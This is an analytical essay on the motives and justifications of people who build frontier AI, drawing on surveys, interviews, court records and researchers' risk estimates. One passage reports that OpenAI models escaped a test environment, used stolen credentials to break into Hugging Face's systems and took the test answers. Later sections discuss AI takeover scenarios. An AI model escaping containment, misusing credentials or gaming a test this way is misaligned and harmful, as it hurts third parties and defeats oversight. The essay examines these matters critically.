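# Why AI researchers build what they fear: motives and justifications in frontier AI development

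## Who builds frontier AI and what counts as a reason

Frontier AI development is the training of AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies do most of it. Many of their employees think the work could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of rival AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement warning that AI development might accelerate beyond human ability to understand or control the results. Thompson pointed out in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that most of them then went back to work and built more powerful AI.

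Some observers conclude that the signers cannot have meant what they signed. The signers may also have a good argument for continuing their work, or they may continue because of pay, curiosity and habit, and have come up with the argument later. Telling these explanations apart requires a few distinctions and some caution about what people's words or actions can prove.

### The companies and their staff

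A frontier laboratory is usually a company or a division of one. Its main product is a general-purpose model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how such a model is developed in a series of overlapping stages. Developers and data workers first collect, clean and standardise a huge number of examples, many of them from the internet. In pretraining, which uses large amounts of computing power, the model learns general patterns from these examples. In post-training, developers use further examples, human ratings and practice on tasks to train the model to follow instructions and carry out long jobs. They continue to monitor and update it after release.

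Safety teams test the models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to control them. Product and sales staff turn the models into revenue, and executives decide what to train and when to release it. All of these groups appear among the July signatories, so the worry extends beyond safety teams. The plain-text copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, pretraining engineers, a recruiter, and an account executive who sells to the public sector.

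According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the three leading AI companies in late 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. China's field is far more crowded. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are well known abroad, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and many others also maintain model families. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month it had reached the top three on the marketplace OpenRouter. So when a researcher in San Francisco says that "others" will build the technology anyway, those others include many more companies than two neighbouring firms.

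### Alignment and recursive self-improvement

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend and, which is harder, to act acceptably in situations it was not trained on. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment while taking a cybersecurity test. The models reached the open internet, used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The goal was a high score, and no one at OpenAI had meant to let the models reach it by theft.

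The larger fear is that a system far more capable than its makers will have the same gap. Such a system might kill people to stop them interfering with its goal, or might kill them incidentally, which the software engineer Goedecke compares to builders paving over an anthill in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. Good behaviour in testing offers limited reassurance. One Google employee who signed the July statement said, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

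Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase only for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. It says the company has not reached that point, though in May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People still chose most of the goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise argues that weak, human-assisted loops of improvement are already running, but leaves open where they lead. Self-improvement could stall if developers cannot evaluate results fast enough, and chip factories take time to build however good the software is.

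The two ideas are worrying mainly when combined. If AI systems do most of the work on the next model, people have less time to notice a misaligned goal and fewer chances to correct it, and the flaw may carry over into the new model. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to hand over the controls to a system that is not clearly aligned.

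### Motive, justification and rationalisation

Suppose a man buys a large car because he likes how it looks. When his sister asks why he bought it, he says that large cars protect their passengers in a crash. His motive is what moved him to buy the car, which was his liking for its look. Passenger safety is his justification, a reason he offers to show that the purchase was sensible, whether or not it influenced his decision. If he looked up the crash tests only after he had paid, so that he would have something to tell her, it is also a rationalisation, which is a justification adopted to defend a choice already made on other grounds. She could probe for this by asking whether bad test results would have made him give up the car.

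She would learn a good deal about her brother from his answer, but nothing about the car. To find out whether the car is safe, she has to read the crash test results, which don't depend on his motives. If he had cared only about safety but misread the results, his justification would have been worthless despite his blameless motive.

Arguments about AI companies make both of these mistakes. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues that stories of rogue AI agents and civilisational disaster generate press and impress investors. That may well be true, and it would explain why companies repeat the stories, but it has no bearing on whether the systems are dangerous. Goedecke defends the researchers' sincerity by pointing out that the belief is old. By 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to shape AI safety culture, was publishing papers about AI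 destroying all human life, long before any AI company was planning a stock-market listing. This is good evidence that the belief did not begin as a sales pitch, but weaker evidence about any particular executive who took it up later. It also does not make the belief true, and Goedecke finds the scenario itself hard to believe.

Both readings can be true. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that the warnings advertise the product, whether or not anyone intends them to. People who believe AI could end civilisation will probably also believe it can handle routine work such as answering email.

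Motive does matter when people have to take a claim on trust. They can check an argument whose premises are public, but almost nobody outside a company can check its account of what an unreleased model did, so it is fair to discount that account if the company has a financial interest in it. Outside confirmation then matters a lot. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion by itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own tests, so a publicity stunt is a poor explanation of the incident.

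A rationalisation is also worth considering, because someone looking for an excuse can find a sound argument. But people who look for support after making a decision tend to stop when they find it, so they have probably given the objections too little attention, even though the argument may be sound.

### Researcher, company, state

An individual researcher, a company and a government each have different options, so a good reason for one can be useless to another.

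A researcher can pick a team, speak up, or leave. Jacob Coxon, who specialised in pretraining, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. In September 2026 he resigned, saying he did not want to take part in an industry-wide rush towards self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and kept his job. The two men appear to agree on the risk, so perhaps they disagree about how much one person's presence inside a company changes, or about what a person can decently be part of.

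A company decides what to train, what to spend on safety and when to release. It also has customers who can leave and investors who expect a return. Experts whom Nolan cites say no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's term for a situation in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed. Whether the companies' real incentives fit that description is an empirical question that the label doesn't settle.

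Unlike companies, governments can impose rules on every developer within their borders at once and negotiate with other states about developers elsewhere. The United States had begun to intervene by the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. A government also has concerns of its own, above all military security and its position relative to China.

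Much confusion comes from mixing up these levels. "We cannot stop alone" may be a fair excuse for a company, but it is also an argument for a government to make everyone stop together. "China will get there first" is an argument addressed to governments, and it takes several further steps to turn it into a reason for a young engineer to accept a job offer. The word "we" easily hides which level is meant. After the Hugging Face breach, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". That is a plan if "we" means OpenAI, but closer to a request if it means the industry or the country.

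### What the evidence can show

Public essays set out justifications more fully than any other source, but the people who write them know that regulators, recruits and investors will read them. When Anthropic published its account of self-improvement in June 2026, the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public (Nolan, 2026). *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found in the account some marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Commercial interest gives a company a reason to exaggerate the power of its models, but less obviously a reason to advertise their dangers, since warnings also invite regulation. Admissions that weaken the author's own case deserve some extra credit. Anthropic's account, for example, reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024,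 but adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Petitions have a different weakness, which is that people choose whether to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reproduces a count that divides the July signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The result is 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google's AI operation, or about 4% of the three together. The employee counts are rough, but no plausible correction turns 4% into a majority. Not signing doesn't show that the other 96% are unworried, since some will not have seen the statement and some may have feared for their jobs. Even the signers disagree. One Anthropic engineer commented that the present pace was not yet dangerous, while an OpenAI researcher wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development.

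Anonymity eases the fear, and 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. Anonymous surveys offer the same protection, but they cover only people who choose to answer, and they record what respondents believe about themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much work with the company's newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If skilled people misjudge their own output, which they can at least try to count, their reports of why they do the work call for even more caution.

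Interviews allow follow-up questions, but their samples are small and unusual. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the recruitment favoured people who already thought about the question. The study's definition of a frontier company also covers only five American companies, and just seven participants worked at one of them, so it provides very little evidence about how staff at Chinese developers see their work.

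The study shows that every group of witnesses has its own slant. Participants said that firm believers in powerful AI tend to leave universities for the frontier companies, and the more sceptical ones added that companies which depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate. Academics have the opposite incentive. One doctoral student said that a researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better successors ever faster, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A difference of opinion between companies and universities therefore doesn't show which side is biased, since both have reasons to believe what their colleagues believe.

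Court records are valuable because they contain messages whose writers did not expect strangers to read them, such as the early emails between OpenAI's founders that Elon Musk's lawsuit made public. But lawyers select the documents that help their side, and testimony can also be distorted by hindsight. A founder who describes in court what he intended ten years earlier knows how the company turned out and what is now at stake, and may sincerely remember a clearer purpose than he had. Former employees may make the same error when they explain why they joined a company they have since denounced.

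Actions that require sacrifice are harder to fake than words. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. People who resign give up salary and influence, so resigning is better evidence of conviction than signing a statement. Staying is much harder to interpret, because it is equally consistent with believing one can make the product safer from inside and with needing the salary. Companies' actions are also hard to interpret. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, and a pause sets back a company in a race. But OpenAI paused after its models had broken into another firm and the victim had gone to law enforcement, so the pause is weak evidence of what the company would have done if nobody outside had noticed.

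## What draws researchers to the work

Researchers at frontier laboratories seldom explain in public why they do the work. Jasmine Sun, a writer who lives among them in San Francisco, asked some of them off the record. She told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that she spoke to each for about an hour, and that they included friends, acquaintances and strangers.

Sun asked researchers what advice they would give a normal American 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, whether libertarian, leftist or uninterested in politics, had no idea. They expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years and thought young people would have an especially hard time. Sun said she probably wouldn't build something she expected to have those effects, so she asked them why they did. Probably the most common answer was that life will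 be far better than ever if the transition goes well. Many also thought somebody would build the technology anyway, so they might as well help improve it and own part of it. A few people she met in AI circles didn't much mind whether humans stayed in charge.

David Krueger gave Canada's parliament a shorter and harsher list of motives, reproduced on openparliament.ca: the belief that somebody else will do it, the desire to make "tons of money", and, for some, the hope that AI will replace humanity.

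Sun's interviews are good evidence that these motives exist, but not of how common each one is, because she drew partly on her own circle and gave no counts. Secrecy let people speak freely, but it also means that nobody else can check the quotations or ask follow-up questions. People will probably defend themselves when a friend asks whether their job feels at odds with their beliefs, so some of what she heard may have been justification.

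### The pull of the problem

Curiosity has little place in either list, though scientists have long admitted to it. In 1954 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, testified at a hearing on his security clearance. He had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but his opposition faded after physicists found a workable design in 1951. He told the hearing that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked.

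In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, why he was doing AI research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", as Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The New Yorker* that November. Hinton didn't present the usual justifications as his motive, and the fact that his answer was unflattering is a reason to believe it.

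For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) conducted long interviews with 15 researchers and technologists, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their fields. Many showed what they call an engineering mindset, an overriding interest in how things work and in building them. One senior AI researcher would have preferred not to think about policy at all because it was "boring and distressing". Another cared little about applications and wanted to know what thinking is.

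The researchers who felt this way didn't deny that somebody should worry about the dangers, but they treated it as a matter of taste that a scientist could leave to others. Nathan and Hyams suggest that quick feedback strengthens this habit, since experiments usually produce results sooner than political arguments do. One interviewee thought the joy of discovery was so strong that scientists would find a reason to continue any line of research, however dangerous. If that is right, curiosity leads scientists to rationalise their work, and they will find their own rationalisations convincing.

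Oddly, though, participants often described their colleagues as uninterested in governance and themselves as exceptions, then discussed regulation with energy and in detail. Either scientists underestimate how much their peers care, or people who care were more likely to agree to an interview. Nathan and Hyams don't claim to know which. They submitted the paper in January 2021, before ChatGPT, and one AI researcher they interviewed said that only a small minority took the arguments about misaligned AI seriously. The indifference they found may have shrunk since then, but I expect the curiosity has faded less.

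Curiosity better explains why people work on AI than why they choose a particular part of it. Getting a model to behave well is also a hard technical problem, and Sun reports that safety research is well funded and respected. A curious person could work on that, or at a university. A frontier laboratory offers access to the most capable models, along with several other attractions.

### Doing good and being there

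The hope Sun heard most often was for an end to disease, goods so cheap that nobody worries about paying for a house, and lives of leisure on a guaranteed income. She thinks this vision sincerely inspires many of the people who hold it. But most Americans want to work, she says, and many are unsure they would like to live forever. So a researcher can mean to benefit humanity and still be mistaken about what other people would consider a benefit.

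The wish to influence events starts from the belief that advanced AI is coming whatever any one person does. On that view the only open question is who will help shape it, and a worried researcher may feel obliged to take part. Sun finds this fatalism more disturbing than the optimism. But she also gives the best reason to take the wish seriously, which is that very few people can do this work, so their personal beliefs carry unusual weight. Her example is Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, which she traces to the convictions of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A new engineer on a large team has much less influence than a chief executive.

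In Sun's summary, such a person's reasoning goes directly from building a safer product to "I might as well get my bag", meaning a share of the money. A person can easily hold both motives because the same job satisfies them.

### Pay, equity and the "permanent underclass"

Sun mentions pay packages of $100 million for researchers whom one laboratory poaches from another, and attributes them to a shortage of people with the skills. These packages go to star researchers and are a poor guide to what an ordinary engineer earns. But technical work paid better than the alternatives well before this boom. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees described technically trained people who took an interest in policy in Washington, then went back to research in California for the salary.

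Much of a technology worker's pay can come as equity, a stake in the company. Equity usually vests, meaning the employee earns it in instalments by staying. On a common four-year schedule, a quarter of the shares vest after the first year and the rest month by month. An engineer with a grant of 4,800 shares who leaves after 18 months keeps 1,800 and loses 3,000. If the share price has risen tenfold since the grant, the shares she loses are worth ten times as much. Jacob Coxon forfeited equity when he resigned from Anthropic.

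Vesting therefore affects decisions to stay more than decisions to join. Rapid progress alarms people who worry about the technology, but it also tends to raise the value of their company, so leaving may cost them the most money when they have the strongest reason to go.

Some researchers also want equity because they fear what will happen if AI takes over most paid work. Wages would no longer be a reliable source of income, and people who own no part of the AI economy may fall into what Silicon Valley calls a permanent underclass. Sun has heard many young workers say that this fear led them to seek a job at a laboratory. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early for such jobs and had chosen their dissertation topics accordingly. *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* describes a conversation between Truex and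 Sun about how much of this talk is tongue-in-cheek. Sun told 80,000 Hours that most people don't literally believe in the underclass, but that the joke still affects where they choose to work.

For a purely selfish person, it can make sense to insure against unemployment by helping to build something that might kill everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks her own work would raise it by one in a million. Taking the job adds almost nothing to her own danger, and her shares make her rich in the 90% of cases where things turn out well. But if the catastrophe is extinction, an added one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths in expectation. Her fear of AI can therefore give her a serious moral reason to decline the job while barely weakening her selfish reasons to take it. Whether her work raises the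 risk at all depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if she stopped.

### What Brockman wrote in private

People seldom admit in interviews that they want to be rich, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, wrote about it in a personal journal, which Elon Musk's lawyers obtained for his lawsuit against the company. In 2017 the founders had decided that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money, and Musk wanted control of it. Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" TechCentral quotes this and the next sentence, in which he complained that accepting Musk's terms would ruin the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

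Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and Local News Matters reports that he agreed he had put in no money to get it. Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* gives his explanation of the entry. He said a billion dollars was the point at which he would feel "good" and stop caring which option he took, and that he had really been asking himself which one would get him out of bed in the morning. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, repeatedly asked why, in that case, he hadn't donated the other $29 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and the judge observed that Brockman hadn't really answered.

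The private journal deserves more weight than testimony given nine years later, but it also records other concerns. OpenAI published longer extracts from November 2017 in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) to answer what it called cherry-picking by Musk. In them, Brockman worries that promising to keep the nonprofit would be "a lie" if the founders changed course three months later. He writes that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", that he and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever want Musk out, and that they would like to get back to work. OpenAI's extracts don't include the line about a billion dollars.

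Brockman was thinking about money, along with honesty, control and his impatience to get on with the research, but this does not show that he built AI for the money. He was choosing between corporate structures. In November he ranked his options as a for-profit company, then a well-funded nonprofit, then quitting to start something new, and he would have kept building AI under all three.

The court did not decide whether greed motivated the founders. Newsday reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited the diary when she allowed the case to go to trial. The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about time limits on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk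 said he would appeal.

OpenAI says that in 2017 Musk wanted majority equity and spoke of accumulating $80 billion for a city on Mars, though it was opposing him in court when it said so. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as an expert for Musk, said that the potential value of human-level AI gives companies an enormous incentive to build it first, which may make safety secondary. On cross-examination he agreed that this would apply to Musk too if Tesla was developing such a system.

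### Colleagues and standing

Loyalty to colleagues is harder to document, but Brockman's notes contain traces of it. He wrote that Sam Altman said in November 2017 that his own views on OpenAI's structure were weak and mattered far less than making Brockman and Sutskever "fully happy". Altman may have been speaking as a friend, or equally as a manager trying to keep two people he couldn't replace, and he may not have drawn the distinction himself. Sutskever had been hard to recruit. Brockman testified that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, and said yes in a text message just before OpenAI's launch.

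Concern about AI's dangers affects a person's status differently among investors than inside the laboratories. The summary published with 80000_Hours's interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Sun herself applies this mainly to investors and start-ups, where a founder can win admiration with a slogan about automating all human labour. It is less true inside the laboratories, which employ many people whom investors would call doomers. Technical safety work earns respect there, partly because eminent researchers such as Hinton have warned of the dangers.

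Sun says that journalists and policy specialists who take extinction seriously risk ridicule from their own professions and earn less than researchers in the laboratories. A young person who is worried about AI and wants both respect and a good income can therefore most easily get both in a technical job, quite possibly at one of the companies she is worried about.

### AI as a successor

A few people are not deterred by the prospect of AI replacing humanity. At a conference where everyone else was worried about humanity's fate, one man told Sun he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show. Another influential figure said he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to people next year. The first man thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans do, while the second may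 simply have found AIs more interesting and been closer to indifferent about humans. Sun calls such views niche and doesn't think most laboratory staff share them.

In the best-known example, Musk testified that he once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, and that Page said it would be fine as long as AI survived. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports the exchange, which Musk said helped motivate OpenAI's founding. This is Musk's own recollection of a private conversation, and it makes him look good.

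Some of this is surely posturing, as Sun's interviewer suggested to her. Sun takes the underclass joke seriously because she can point to people who changed jobs over it. She gives no comparable evidence for the successor view, and it would be hard to find, since people who hope AI will replace humanity and people who hope it will cure cancer may apply for the same jobs. The belief matters more for what its holders would accept than for where they work. Someone who considers human extinction progress if a greater intelligence takes our place has little reason to support a slowdown meant to prevent it. But even that person should want to know whether the particular AI that replaced us would be worth anything, and greater intelligence alone doesn't settle that.

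### When every motive recommends the same job

Asking what someone would have done without a given reason, as the sister could about the car, works less well when several reasons point the same way. Suppose a researcher loves the problems, earns a fortune and believes she is making AI safer, and any one of these would be enough to keep her in the job. She would stay on an ordinary salary because she loves the problems, and she would stay if the work were dull because of the money. She can truthfully deny that any single motive keeps her there, even though together they do.

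A researcher may not know what draws her to the work. A senior biologist told Nathan and Hyams, laughing, that he understood other people's minds better than his own.

People's choices reveal more about their motives when those motives pull in different directions. In its early days DeepMind, now part of Google, had no product and no business plan, and Sun recounts that it was running out of money because almost no investor would back it. Anyone who joined then had little reason to expect to get rich, so curiosity or conviction is the likelier explanation. We can't infer the same about someone who joins in 2026. Sun has also watched independent writers and policy advocates leave for jobs at the laboratories. She thinks nobody can do credible journalism or advocacy on a laboratory's payroll, and if so, these people gave up public influence for something else. Some may disagree with her and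 expect to have more influence inside.

Another test is whether an employee stays once her shares have vested and she can sell them. If she leaves soon afterwards, she had probably stayed for the money. If she stays even though she no longer needs the salary, curiosity, influence and status become likelier explanations, but she may also just want more money. Molo was raising that possibility when he asked Brockman about the other $29 billion.

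## How dangerous researchers think their work is

Researchers need to justify building AI only if they think it could do harm, and how good the justification has to be depends on how much harm they expect and how soon. Few of these researchers have given numerical estimates, and those who have were often answering different questions.

### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including nine academics and four people who had left a frontier company. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewers asked how this risk compared with other AI risks, not how likely it was to end in catastrophe, so someone who thought every AI risk was small could have given the same answer.

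Most of their reasons were about speed. In 18 interviews, participants worried that automated research would amplify every other danger from AI, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Participants talked about power in six interviews, usually because they feared that whoever automated research first would gain a lead nobody else could close. Six participants also talked about people, including AI researchers, losing their jobs or relevance.

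Only two participants rejected recursive self-improvement outright, although 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, saying that people inside the laboratories had seen how fast the models improved and how one objection after another proved false.

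If insiders hold their views because of what they learned on the job, they deserve more trust than outsiders. But the divide could equally arise because believers tend to move to the companies, where, participants said, leaders raise the subject and encourage staff to discuss it. Testing these explanations would require interviewing the same researchers before and after they changed jobs, and Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once. The four participants who had left a company held mixed views, but that group is too small to settle much.

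The interview analysis also has weaknesses. The first author coded the transcripts alone, and Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study, sorted participants' positions for the charts. Still, one of the participants' forecasts has held up well. Seventeen expected AI to master programming before research, and by the following May Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

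In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate probabilities by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk within their expertise. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts went through up to three rounds between September and November 2025.

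A catastrophe in this study means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy. That is a much lower threshold than extinction, since one very bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage.

Assuming that governments and companies added no new safeguards, the panel gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance. It put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards, the first two estimates fell to about 12%. The risk from AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell by eight points, to 9%. Environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power all stayed above 10%.

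These percentages can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several risks. The description of the safeguards was deliberately brief, so the experts probably had different policies in mind. Even so, the panel evidently thought sensible precautions would remove less than half of the danger from the most dangerous capabilities.

The experts held developers of general-purpose models most responsible for dealing with the risks, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the public were the most exposed, and gave them moderate responsibility at most. Only nine panellists said they worked at a frontier company, so these views are largely those of people outside the companies building frontier models. Some panellists had put themselves forward, and all panellists rated risks in their own specialities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that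 both facts may have inflated the estimates.

### What researchers thought before 2024

The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, the same as in both earlier surveys. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, so either fewer respondents gave high estimates or their high estimates were somewhat lower.

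Many AI researchers expected AI to benefit humanity but also thought it might end in disaster. In 2023, 68% of those surveyed thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Interviews from the same period suggest that many researchers had given the question little thought. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates spoke with 97 machine-learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two large conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. More than a fifth thought humanity would never build general human-level AI, and about a third of those who did expect it thought it would arrive within 50 years. The interviewees were split over whether highly intelligent systems would dangerously fail to do what their designers intended. Some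 of those who didn't want to work on the problem said it wasn't theirs to address.

Krueger, who co-wrote the interview study with Field, told Canadian parliamentarians that human extinction was a taboo subject for most of his time in the field. He had worried about it since 2012 and hoped to learn that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but he found that nobody was really thinking about it.

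That taboo has largely disappeared from the frontier companies, whose staff now sign public statements on the subject. It is harder to say whether the typical researcher's estimate has risen. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in late 2025 it still said the results were forthcoming.

### Insiders who give a number

In his public reply to Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.

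His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference among conference authors surveyed in 2023. Both may be right, since senior people at a frontier company see unreleased models, which most conference authors do not. Many senior staff at Anthropic also joined early because the company promised to take safety seriously, so they may have been more worried from the start.

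Paul Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). For years he believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He has since publicly changed his mind, saying in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

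In November, Christiano opened the first of three lectures in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying it was reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. His warning was mainly about a loss of control, with mass death as a probable consequence, whereas Hubinger's figure is for the death of everyone.

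He also put the risk of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview published the same month, he gave a one-in-three chance that an AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen. If a takeover requires an AI of that kind, the two figures imply that he sees about a 30% chance that such a system, once built, would take over. That fits his view that no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

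### What a 10% chance means here

Hubinger's 10% expresses how strongly he expects AI to kill everyone within ten years. It isn't a measured frequency, like the failure rate of a light bulb, because there are no known cases to count. He thinks the event is at least as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten without looking.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. If forecasters give many days a 10% chance of rain, it should rain on about a tenth of them, but extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Survival would also be weak evidence. Suppose you think the chance of extinction within ten years is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives those ten years, you should favour the lower figure, but only by 53% to 47%. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of catastrophic harm to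 humanity at 20% within 20 years, admitted that such numbers "are all just gut feelings", according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*.

Researchers' intuitive estimates of the risk from AI depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that its 2023 survey randomly divided respondents into groups and gave each a slightly different question. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Its median answer was 5%. A second group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Its median answer was 10%, though it should have been no higher than the first group's, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

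A different prompt can have a far larger effect. In an earlier forecasting study, some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw the ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this effect, and that people who meant one in a million would be more likely to type 0% or 1% than 5%. This is reasonable, but it supports the rough size of the estimates more than the difference between 5% and 10%.

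Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the opinions of people who chose to attend a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, their median estimate was about 50%, ten times the figure AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. Differences between the questions and two years of progress in AI may explain part of the gap, but self-selection seems the most likely cause.

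AI Impacts took more care over this. It wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, paid respondents, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Fifteen per cent took part. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of superhuman AI gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so activists with an interest in the result can't have produced it. But many of the answers behind the field's best-known estimate therefore came from people who had barely thought about the question.

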